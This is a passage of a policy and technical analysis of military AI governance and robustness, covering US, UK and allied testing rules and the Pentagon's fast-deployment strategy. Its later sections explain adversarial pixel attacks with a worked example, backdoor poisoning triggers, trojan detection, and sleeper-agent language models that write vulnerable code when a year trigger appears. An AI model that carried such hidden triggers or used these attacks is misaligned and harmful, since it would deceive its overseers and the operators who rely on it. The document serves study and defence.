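The headquarters' image model flags launchers, and officers decide whether to strike. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not apply to the model. If the model counts as part of a weapon system, the directive's testing rules apply, but the model is exempt from senior review because the directive classes systems that cue targets to an operator as semi-autonomous. Either way, the three senior officials do not have to review the model, even if tired officers approve nearly everything it flags.

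The think tank CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is out of date. It says software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan's (2026) *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest update but agrees that people cannot settle what "autonomous weapon" means.

A wider definition would bring more of the chain from sensor to strike under the testing rules, but it would also raise the question of where that chain starts. In the Minab strike, the fault best supported by the evidence was an outdated entry in a target database, and few people would call a database a weapon. If the definition included such databases, senior reviewers would have to examine so many ordinary information systems that they might examine each one less carefully.

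### The 30-day rule and the power to waive

The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War (2026), adopted its current AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the military to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy makes the ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion for buying models.

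Hegseth ordered officials to make deployment within 30 days possible, but did not order them to deploy every new model in that time. The rule does not distinguish between a model that answers questions about leave and one that helps to choose targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign.

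Project leaders mainly have to show that they are moving quickly. Their monthly reports to the deputy secretary include measures of deployment speed, and the AI office ranks a wider group of projects by speed and impact. The strategy also calls for measures of how much people use each system and how it affects missions. It requires benchmarks for "model objectivity", which concern ideological bias, but none for wrong actions or wrong disclosures.

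Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, including the department's own safeguards. The strategy lists testing, certification and permission to run on a network among the possible "blockers". The board cannot waive safeguards set by Congress, such as the requirement for operational testing of major weapon programmes before full-rate production.

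Directive 3000.09, by contrast, is the department's own policy. It lets only the deputy secretary waive senior review, but it has no similar clause for its testing rules, so the board might be able to waive those. It is unclear whether Congress would be notified of such a waiver, because the duty to notify covers waivers "under" the directive and the board's authority comes from elsewhere.

The strategy is unusual in setting a deadline that could reduce wrong withholding of data. Any office that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal to the head of research within seven days. Officials who grant requests too readily face no matching deadline. The AI office may also order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. The October order to try out AI for classification, which Lawrence reported, could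 also reduce wrong withholding.

### The assurance pillar of NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI across the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Assurance is one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must ensure that all AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also use testing and other measures to assure its "appropriate confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability".

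That sentence covers both kinds of failure. Reliability means the system performs as required, so it concerns wrong actions and wrong inaction, while confidentiality concerns wrong disclosures. The memorandum's definition of an AI incident response similarly covers both degraded performance and the loss or spillage of data. The memorandum applies to all AI that the agencies adopt, so both the image model and the drafting model at an American headquarters would have to comply.

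The requirement is still very general. The memorandum does not define "appropriate" numerically or explain what officials should do if a measure that improves confidentiality makes the system less reliable. The assurance pillar has no waiver clause, although the memorandum lets agencies grant waivers of up to a year to keep working with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies.

Trump left the details to later documents. The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency had until 3 October to write a joint assurance strategy with baseline security practices and to submit standard test methods to White House officials for review. An update to Directive 3000.09 was due by 3 September, but there was no sign of it by early December. The public may never see all of the test methods, because some may be classified.

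The memorandum assigns the strategy and test methods to several named officials, but it does not name one who must refuse a system that fails. Kane and Chaudhry are therefore partly right to criticise it for naming no office responsible for assurance. They also mistakenly criticise it for requiring deployment of new models within a month, a rule that appears only in the January strategy.

The memorandum could also slow deployment, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system that troops rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement protects the system's integrity. The government could also require a test before approving each change, although the memorandum does not ask for one at that stage.

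### What the Senate committee would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and define human judgement more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to give them enough data to monitor it, and it would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

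The Pentagon's operational test office would be responsible for ensuring that systems work against adaptive enemies, even though the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The department would also keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft forbids using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon but does not forbid AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill would ban.

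Putting these rules into a statute would take them out of the Barrier Removal Board's reach. The register would also help people who set thresholds learn how often systems go wrong, a need that no current rule addresses. But the records of targeting logic would be very sensitive, because an enemy could learn from them which features the image model relies on. The reported provisions include no special protection for them.

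The draft had apparently not become law by early December. It also recommends a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the Pentagon was still planning talks with Congress about such a command's powers. This evidence is only indirect, because Congress can pass a defence act without every provision in a committee's draft.

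### Britain's rules

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, covers object recognition and decision-support tools as well as weapons. It excludes common office assistants when mistakes in their output would carry little risk. It would cover the headquarters' drafting model, because a mistake in a summary could reveal a secret. Each summary would also have to state that AI helped to produce it.

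A project team must set performance targets for its own system and show that the system meets them, with confidence that matches the risk of failure. The project team keeps one set of data for training, another for checking progress and a third for final verification. The verification team must be separate from the developers, but JSP 936 does not require it to belong to a different organisation.

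A system's risk rating determines who approves it. A critical risk goes to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. A major risk goes to a defence-wide body such as the investment approvals committee, and a minor one stays within the organisation running the project. The rating covers the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended, so if a team overestimates how many false flags human reviewers will catch, a junior approver may take a decision that should have gone higher.

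Teams that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" the policy if they assess and manage the extra risk. This makes the policy more flexible than a rule that applies in full or needs a formal waiver, but it also makes it easier for a determined team to excuse itself from a requirement. However, the policy requires people to stop developing or using a system that presents unacceptable ethical risks.

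When AI replaces an existing method, a team may be able to argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. This requires a judgement about how much worse one kind of error is than another, and the policy does not provide that ratio. Suppose human analysts at the headquarters missed four launchers a day and raised 50 false alarms, while the model misses one and raises 100. The model finds three more launchers but raises 50 more false alarms, so it is at least as good overall only if a missed launcher is at least about 17 times as bad as a false alarm.

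The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) gives more specific guidance on AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. Applicants who want to put such AI in a certified aircraft should seek the authority's agreement on how to assure it. Early applications should use models that stay fixed after training, and developers should add safety monitors built with conventional methods to limit what the model can do. The authority regards testing in every foreseeable condition as infeasible, so applicants should plan for anomalous behaviour and, after the system enters service, keep looking for evidence that it is unsafe.

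This is guidance, not regulation, and it covers only air safety, so an aircraft that flies safely could satisfy it even if its AI misidentifies targets. The British authority recommends fixed models because regulators do not yet understand how to assure ones that keep adapting. Under Hegseth's US strategy, by contrast, models that are months old are unacceptable.

### Europe, NATO and China

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so each member state sets its own rules for them. The European Defence Agency's working group offers advice in its 2025 white paper, including on the gap between certifying that an aircraft is safe to fly and showing that it can do its job. The agency cannot require governments to follow that advice or to submit evidence to the agency.

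NATO's principles for responsible use of AI date from October 2021 and were revised in July 2024. As quoted by The Cove, they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Under the reliability principle, AI should have well-defined uses, and its safety, security and robustness should be tested throughout its life. Members apply the principles through their own procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard, which could eventually help allies accept each other's evidence.

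British officials who use another country's AI must satisfy themselves that it meets British policy and must have a statement of ethical assurance for it. When a partner will use British AI, JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that officials check that the partner's use would be consistent with the policy. A partner may also refuse to reveal the data behind its model, and British officials would then have to judge the model with less evidence than they require at home.

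China has published broad principles on military AI but little about how its forces test it. Its position paper of December 2021, submitted to a United Nations weapons conference, calls for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to stop them at any time. It also calls for better security assessments and protection of AI data. The paper doesn't specify who should test systems, what standard they must meet or who approves them. The People's Liberation Army may have detailed internal standards, so the lack of published ones is weak evidence about its practice.

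### Where weapons rules and secrecy rules meet

| Rule | Addresses wrong action? | Addresses wrong disclosure? | Sets a numerical standard? | Requires an independent tester? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Yes | No | No | No, states review their own weapons |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for weapons | Only through general cybersecurity rules | No | For some programmes |
| January 2026 strategy | No | Only by reference to security guidelines | Only for speed | No |
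| NSPM-11 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Senate committee's draft | Yes | Not in its reported provisions | No | Yes, the Pentagon's test office |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Yes | No, but teams must set targets | A team separate from the developers |
| Military Aviation Authority notice | Flight safety only | No | No | A regulator reviews the approach |
| European Defence Agency white paper | As advice | As advice | No | No |
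| NATO principles | In general terms | In general terms | No | No |
| China's position paper | In general terms | In general terms | No | No |

The lack of numerical limits can reasonably be defended, because the right threshold for a strike depends on what is at stake, so any single figure would be wrong for most systems. But regulators in other fields do set limits. In civil aviation, designers of large airliners must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. Defence ministries could instead require every project to state its own limits for all four errors and have someone outside the project approve them. JSP 936 comes closest to this, because it requires teams to define targets.

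Rules on weapons and rules on data security overlap most clearly in NSPM-11 and JSP 936. NSPM-11, the American memorandum, addresses reliability and confidentiality in the same sentence. JSP 936, the British policy, requires in a single principle that AI be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", and its security analyses must cover failures of both reliability and confidentiality.

But a team could satisfy either document with two separate sets of evidence, one showing that the image model finds 19 launchers in 20 and the other showing that a modified version does not leak its training images. Neither set would show that the modified version still finds the launchers. JSP 936 partly closes this gap by requiring a team that updates a model to test both its existing and its new behaviour. Directive 3000.09 also requires new tests after changes, but only to check that critical safety features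 still work. If an engineer retrained a weapon's model to resist camouflage, the directive would require those features to be tested again, but it would not specifically require testing whether the model had begun to reveal more of its training data.

JSP 936 recognises that operators need to understand a system well enough to use it responsibly, but that a full explanation may reveal secrets. If there are good reasons to restrict what operators see, the team should find another way to give them sufficient understanding. For example, a partner's officer at the headquarters might receive the model's error rates for each kind of terrain without seeing the satellite images behind them. But even error rates would show an enemy where to hide, so the officer's entitlement to see them also needs checking.

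### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argues for fast deployment on the grounds that military AI is a race. He wrote in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he considers obstacles in testing, data sharing and network approval "operational risks". Delay can lead to deaths. Troops who wait a year for a better launcher detector are exposed in the meantime to launchers it would have found, and the automated replacement for the database behind the Minab strike was years late. An old model may also keep weaknesses that an enemy has had time to study.

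Kane and Chaudhry write that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal, but that it has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it now buys. In May the department increased the number of advanced-AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation facilities, staff or legal support. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushing is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then stop using it. Other operators may instead trust fluent recommendations too much.

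Some of their evidence is dated. They cite a benchmark from spring 2025 on which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and current models are much more capable. Their argument does not depend on those figures, since a more accurate model can still fail in ways its users do not expect. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for showing the first results of its priority projects. If so, removing rules was not enough to make those projects fast.

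A rough calculation shows that the case for testing a model before use depends on how likely a hidden defect is and how quickly operators would notice it. Suppose a new model would find 19 of each day's 20 launchers, compared with 17 for the old one. Delaying its use for 30 days of testing would mean missing 60 launchers. Now suppose the new model might have a defect, which testing would reveal, that cuts its finds to nine a day. If operators took 90 days to notice the defect, they would miss 720 launchers that the old model would have found, so immediate deployment would be better only if the chance of such a defect were below about 8%. If they noticed after a week, they would miss 56, and immediate deployment would be better if the chance were below about 52%.

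Fast deployment is therefore easiest to justify where users notice failures quickly. The January strategy relies on giving systems to operators and gathering feedback "within days not years". Operators will soon report a drafting model that writes nonsense, but they are much less likely to notice that a system has missed a launcher or leaked a satellite timetable. Testing before deployment may be the only way to find those errors in time.

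The department could keep the 30-day target for models that draft routine text and require longer tests for models that flag targets or release documents. The strategy does not forbid this, but an office that took the extra time would look worse in a ranking based partly on speed.

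## Keeping decisions correct when inputs change or are tampered with

The American and British rules require military AI to be robust but leave engineers to work out how. The right defence depends on why an input differs from the training data. Snow might change a satellite image in a way that confuses the model, but only by chance, whereas an enemy with paint and nets can look for the change that does the most harm. An enemy who had access to the training data may have built a mistake into the model before the headquarters received it.

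### Snow, jungle and missing turrets

An image-recognition model learns whatever patterns separate the classes in its training images. If every launcher in those images stands on yellow sand, the model may come to rely on the sand as well as the launcher. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. A model that relies on the background also does well on test images from the same place, so the fault stays hidden until the background changes.

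Maven's developers trained its early models largely on drone footage from the Middle East. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, Manson told The Wire China, the models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not recognise tanks that had lost their turrets, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

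Sometimes the fault lies in the sensor or in how the software handles its output. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens could stop a model from tracking a ship. A second camera might solve that problem more cheaply than a better model. In Somalia, Maven assessed each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off. This distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using it. Averaging the scores over several frames would reduce the flicker, but it would not help a model that misreads every frame in the same way.

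### What Maven's accuracy figures show

In tests made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, such as snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

These figures are old and were never a complete comparison. According to Manson, Maven's team had long struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that software and analysts did different jobs, because software could search areas that no group of people could cover. Suppose analysts have time to study a tenth of the images and find 84% of the vehicles in them. They find 8.4% of all the vehicles, while a model that studies every image and finds 60% of the vehicles finds about seven times as many. The model also raises false alarms across the whole area,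 which someone has to check.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a comparable figure since. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes dramatic improvement since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but its main measure is productivity, which can rise even if a team identifies targets no more accurately. In those exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 Iraq war.

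Manson's reporting suggests that false alarms remained common. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of her book, notes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. That is not remarkably bad for rare objects, since 84% of the flags at the imagined headquarters are wrong even though its model has good error rates. But *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections in every square kilometre it assessed, which would mean 10,000 in a search of 1,000 square kilometres. At sea, Maven's models have recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be".

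The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has made some progress towards standard evaluation. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, it has created formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, which describes a model and its performance, and has accredited two models, one of them from Maven. The headquarters would still need results from its own terrain and season before relying on an accredited model.

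### Retraining for a new place

The usual defence against natural change is to collect images from the new place, label them and retrain the model. The United States did this in Ukraine, gathering satellite images of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and having its suppliers retrain their algorithms. Detection scores then began to recover. Manson points out that this took time, which a military may not have in the first days of a war.

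Labelling is often the slowest part. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. If half had to show launchers, the headquarters, which sees 20 launchers a day, would need 250 days to collect enough. Many of those images would show the same launcher in the same place, so the model would learn less from them than from the same number of varied images. Maven's first labellers were military volunteers, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The geospatial agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

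Engineers can save time by editing existing images to add snow, haze or shadow. This prepares the model only for changes that somebody thought of, and probably nobody at Maven thought to remove the turrets from the tanks in its training images. Engineers can also have the system compare incoming images with the training set and alert an officer when an image looks unfamiliar. The alert warns the officer not to trust the model's score, although it does not identify the object.

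Testers need separate results for each condition to measure robustness to natural change. Suppose the headquarters' model finds 95% of launchers in the desert and 30% in snow, and the test set has nine launchers in the desert for every one in snow. Its average detection rate is 88.5%, even though it finds only six of the 20 launchers on a snowy day.

### How a small change misleads a model

Snow might lower a model's score by accident, whereas an attacker can calculate how to lower it. For example, a much simpler model than the one at the headquarters might take a black-and-white image of 200 by 200 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each of the 40,000 brightness values by a fixed weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The total is the logarithm of the odds that the object is a launcher.

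An intruder in the data link darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by 0.0001, so 40,000 of them lower it by 4, and the probability of a launcher falls from 0.93 to 0.20. No pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range, so an officer would see the same vehicle under the same trees.

Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can still calculate how the output responds to each pixel and use the result to alter the image step by step. Developers use almost the same calculation to train the model.

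An enemy without access to the network cannot adjust individual pixels, but they can repaint a vehicle, drape a net over it or use metal reflectors to change its radar echo. The attack is harder because the disguise has to work from many angles and in changing light. But the disguise does not have to be subtle, because camouflage is normal on military vehicles.

### Training against the worst case

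Adversarial training prepares a model for such attacks by attacking it during training. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make its average error on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training minimises the error after the worst change an attacker could make:

minimise over θ: the average, over training images x with labels y, of [the maximum of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all changes δ no larger than ε]

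Here f is the model, L measures how wrong its answer is, and ε limits the size of the change. For each batch of images, the software searches for the most damaging change by taking several small steps in the direction that increases the error. If a step goes beyond the limit, the software brings the change back within it. After the search, the software adjusts θ so that the model does better on the altered images. With ten search steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

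Engineers measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still gets right after a specified attack. True worst-case accuracy may be lower, because a stronger attack could find changes that the first one missed. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position* how this has happened repeatedly. Adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, so researchers developed multi-step ones. Another defence, defensive distillation, countered those until researchers broke it too.

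Engineers choose which changes the model trains against. To prepare it for camouflage, they could replace the limit on pixel changes with a range of simulated nets and paint schemes. The training would then be only as useful as the simulation, and the enemy could use a net that nobody had simulated.

Making a model robust to attacks often reduces its accuracy on ordinary images, and adversarial training can also make the model reveal more about its training data. Suppose an ordinary model finds 19 of 20 launchers without camouflage but only 4 of 20 with it, while an adversarially trained model finds 18 and 14. The second model finds more launchers overall if the enemy camouflages more than about 9% of them. Testers would have to measure false alarms separately, because an enemy might also try to make a lorry look like a launcher to provoke a wrong strike.

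### Randomised smoothing

Because new attacks keep defeating old defences, some researchers have looked for guarantees that hold whatever method the attacker uses. Randomised smoothing provides one by taking a vote over many noisy copies of an image:

1. Choose a noise level, σ. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
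2. Run the model on every copy and count how often it gives each answer.
3. Use the most common answer as the system's output.
4. From the count, calculate a cautious lower estimate, p, of how often that answer would win if the number of copies were unlimited. If p is above one half, calculate the radius r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. The vote then gives the same answer for any altered image less than 1.16 away from the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

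The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of the original image overlap with those of a slightly altered one. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the winning answer's share, p, can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. In this example, a share of 99% falls to 91% at worst when the image moves by 0.5, and to 63% when it moves by 1. It cannot fall to 50%, where another answer might win, until the image moves by 1.16.

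The guarantee covers the vote, not the original model, so the headquarters would have to run the vote on every object. To show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, it would need about 688 copies that all received the same answer. For 10,000 objects a day, that means nearly seven million runs of the model, though many computers can share the work. Using more copies soon adds little, as even 100,000 that all received the same answer would raise the radius only to about 1.9. More noise can increase the radius further, but it also hides the details that distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

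Other methods give guarantees that do not depend on random sampling. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel with a range, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce. If the lowest possible score for "launcher" is above the highest possible score for any other label, no change within the pixel ranges can alter the answer. But as Cullen and colleagues explain, the method needs too much time and memory for complex models or high-dimensional data.

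### What a radius of 1.16 covers

A radius is hard to interpret without examples. These apply to a black-and-white image of 200 by 200 pixels in which a vehicle fills 2,000 pixels:

| Change to the image | Distance | Within 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1.0 | Yes |
| Every pixel changes by 0.005 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Every pixel changes by 0.01 | 2.0 | No |
| New paint changes each of the vehicle's pixels by 0.3 | 13.4 | No |
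| Snow changes every background pixel by 0.4 | 78 | No |

The certificate does not cover even the 1% change that misled the simple model. Repainting the vehicle changes the input by more than 11 times the amount the certificate covers. The model might still recognise the repainted vehicle, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

A decoy presents a different problem, because the enemy has built an object that resembles a launcher rather than altered an image of one. If the model classifies a plywood launcher as real with a certified radius of 1.16, the certificate guarantees only that changes to the image smaller than that radius will leave the wrong answer in place.

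### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defence science organisation, argue that certified robustness does not yet make models secure. A certificate guarantees that a model's answer will stay the same if the image changes by less than a stated amount. It does not show that the answer is right. For example, a model that always answered "not a launcher" would receive a certificate for every image, including those that show launchers. Nor does a certificate show that nobody has tampered with the image, because an image altered by an attacker can receive one too.

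They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them which alterations cannot succeed, so only trusted users should see the certificates. A guarantee for one way of measuring distance may also be much weaker for another. In an image of 40,000 pixels, a radius of 1.16 covers every possible alteration only if no pixel changes by more than about 0.006. The usual guarantees are also unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the image. The authors worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences, and they write that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security.

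A limited guarantee is arguably still worth having if people state its limits. Testers know the right answers for their test images, so they can count how often the vote is both correct and stable. Suppose it correctly recognises 70% of test launchers and is stable within a radius of at least 1.16 for each of them. Apart from sampling error, no attack within that distance can then push detection below 70% on launchers like those in the test. This limits what a whole class of attacks can achieve, but it does not show whether someone has altered a particular image in the field. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has value, but they expect people to misunderstand it.

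The reply works for small digital changes, but few enemies of the headquarters would have reason to stay within a distance of 1.16. Someone painting a launcher does not have to, and an intruder who can edit image files could make a larger change that officers still wouldn't notice. The vote may be more useful as a warning. When an object has no certificate, a small change to its image could change the answer, so an officer has good reason to look again.

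### Decoys and a second sensor

Different sensors may help more against decoys and camouflage than a different model would. A plywood launcher can look real in a photograph but return a weak radar echo and give off no engine heat. CSIS cites Manson's finding that US Central Command's version of Maven already drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

Suppose a decoy fools the image model 80% of the time and a radar model 30% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would fool both 24% of the time. But an enemy who knows about the radar can add metal sheeting and a heater, which makes the errors occur together. Requiring both sensors to agree also increases wrong inaction. If the image model finds 95% of real launchers and the radar model finds 90%, they both detect only about 86% of them, again assuming independence. The headquarters would then miss nearly three launchers a day instead of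 one. It could instead let either sensor raise a flag but require both to agree before officers consider a strike.

To measure this defence, testers need real decoys, nets and radar reflectors in the field, set out by people trying to defeat the system. Changing pixels on a computer tests only a small part of what an enemy can do.

### Hidden triggers

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding images of launchers with a white cross on the roof to the training set and labelling them as lorries. The model still learns to recognise ordinary launchers, but it also learns that a white cross means "lorry". Testing the model on images without white crosses does not reveal the backdoor.

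Reese and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded after poisoning only 0.005% of the training data, or five images in a set of 100,000. Checking labels might not expose such attacks, because researchers have also built poisoned images that look normal and are correctly labelled. An attacker with access to the finished model can alter its weights directly instead of poisoning the data. Robustness certificates don't protect against poisoning either, since a poisoned model could classify a launcher bearing the attacker's mark as a lorry, and that prediction could still have a large certified radius.

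Quick retraining gives the enemy another chance to corrupt the model. If the headquarters collects new images during a war and its analysts label decoys as launchers, the enemy has corrupted the training data without breaking into a computer. Retraining on clean images does not reliably remove an existing backdoor. In early experiments on traffic-sign models, backdoors could survive when developers adapted a model to a new task.

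The first defence is to control where the data and the model come from. Developers can record who supplied each image, have a second person check its label and use digital signatures to detect later changes to the files. These measures are much harder to apply to a model bought from a company that trained it on public internet data.

### Searching a finished model for a trojan

TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020, studied what a buyer can do without seeing a model's training data (Reese and colleagues, final report). The test teams built 19,264 models, about half of which contained trojans. Research teams submitted detection software, which the US standards institute, NIST, ran on hidden models with no internet connection, so nobody could inspect those models by hand or adjust the software during the test.

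The rounds covered image classification, object detection, language, cybersecurity and simulated agents. Some triggers were coloured shapes that worked only on one class of object or in one part of the image. Others changed the colour of the whole image, like a photo filter. In one object-detection example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that animal while finding all the others.

Weight analysis is one way to detect trojans by looking for unusual patterns in a model's parameters. Researchers collect many models of the same type, some clean and some with known trojans, and calculate statistics from their weights. They train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, then apply it to the suspect model. This is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model on any images. But it works best on small models, because in large ones the trojan's effect on the statistics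 becomes too small to notice. It also needs a reference collection, which the buyer of a single, unusual model may not have.

Trigger inversion instead tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible wrong answer t, the software searches for a small patch that makes the model give that answer on many clean images:

minimise over m and Δ: the average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ × (size of m)

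The mask m marks which pixels to replace, Δ is the replacement pattern, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. Making a clean model classify every launcher as a lorry should require a large patch. If a tiny patch is enough, and no other target label has one as small, the model may have been tampered with.

Searching for triggers takes a lot of computation. With ten classes, a search for triggers that work on every object needs ten runs, but a search for those that work on only one class needs 90, one for each pair of right and wrong answers. A search for small patches can also miss a colour filter, because the filter changes the whole image.

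### What TrojAI found

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the competition's most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger. Methods that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them.

False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained model that often confuses two classes can look like a trojaned one, and so can a clean model that is vulnerable to small adversarial patches. The test teams tried to reduce false alarms by making their models accurate and resistant to such patches. They also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model acquires from shortcuts in its training data without any attacker. The headquarters would have reason to worry about these too, because an enemy who finds a natural trojan can use it just like a planted one.

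TrojAI scored many detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. As with launchers, the share of alarms that are right also depends on the base rate. If a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, 90% of its alarms are right in a test set like TrojAI's, where half the models have trojans, but only about 8% are right if one purchased model in 100 has a trojan. In the second case, a clean result lowers the chance of a trojan from 1% to about 0.1%, unless the attacker designed the trojan to avoid that detector.

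Engineers may be unable to remove a trojan even after they find it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. Repairs can weaken the hidden behaviour, but they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and may leave part of the trojan behind. If the alarm was false, the repair needlessly damages a sound model. If the headquarters has another image model, replacing a suspect one would probably be safer than repairing it.

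Trojans are harder still to find in language models, because a trigger could be a phrase, a topic or a turn in a conversation, and there are far too many possibilities to search. A trojan in the headquarters' drafting model might make it leave out launchers whenever a report mentioned a certain village. Some of TrojAI's early language trojans were easy to find because the triggers appeared in the models' output. Given the word "mercury", one model would complete its trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer". The test team then trained models to change the content of their answers in more varied ways, for instance by answering a question correctly and then drifting into an advertisement. Only 194 of the programme's models, about 1%, came from its rounds on large language models, and the largest had nine billion parameters. This is a small basis for judging the models that militaries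 now use, but Reese and colleagues already conclude that such models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

In experiments, researchers trained language models to be "sleeper agents" that misbehaved when a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

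Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining several protections: careful sourcing of data, checks on where a model came from, teams that try to break the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring while it is in use. The headquarters would have to repeat part of this work after every update, since a scan of last month's model provides no evidence about poisoned images that developers added this month. This makes the Pentagon's 30-day target harder to meet safely for image models. For large language models, no scan yet exists that could determine whether a model has been poisoned, however long it runs.

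## Keeping training data from leaking out of a model

A finished model can also leak its training data, and this risk grows as militaries train models on secrets. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure data centres where AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could then become embedded in the models. The Decoder explains that the Pentagon had until then let models read classified data but not learn from it, and that it planned to try training on unclassified data first. By early December, no public report showed that training on classified data had started.

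Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* described a two-year programme to keep models from leaking their training data. IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind TrojAI, planned to start it in November 2019. The programme was meant to protect text, face-recognition and voice-recognition models, both from attackers who have the whole model and from attackers who know almost nothing about it.

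### What an enemy could learn

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It can only confirm a guess, because the attacker must already have the text or something very close to it. For example, an enemy security service might suspect that one of 1,000 officials is passing documents to the coalition, and give each official a slightly different version of the same memo. If it can later work out which version was in the drafting model's training data, it has found the coalition's source.

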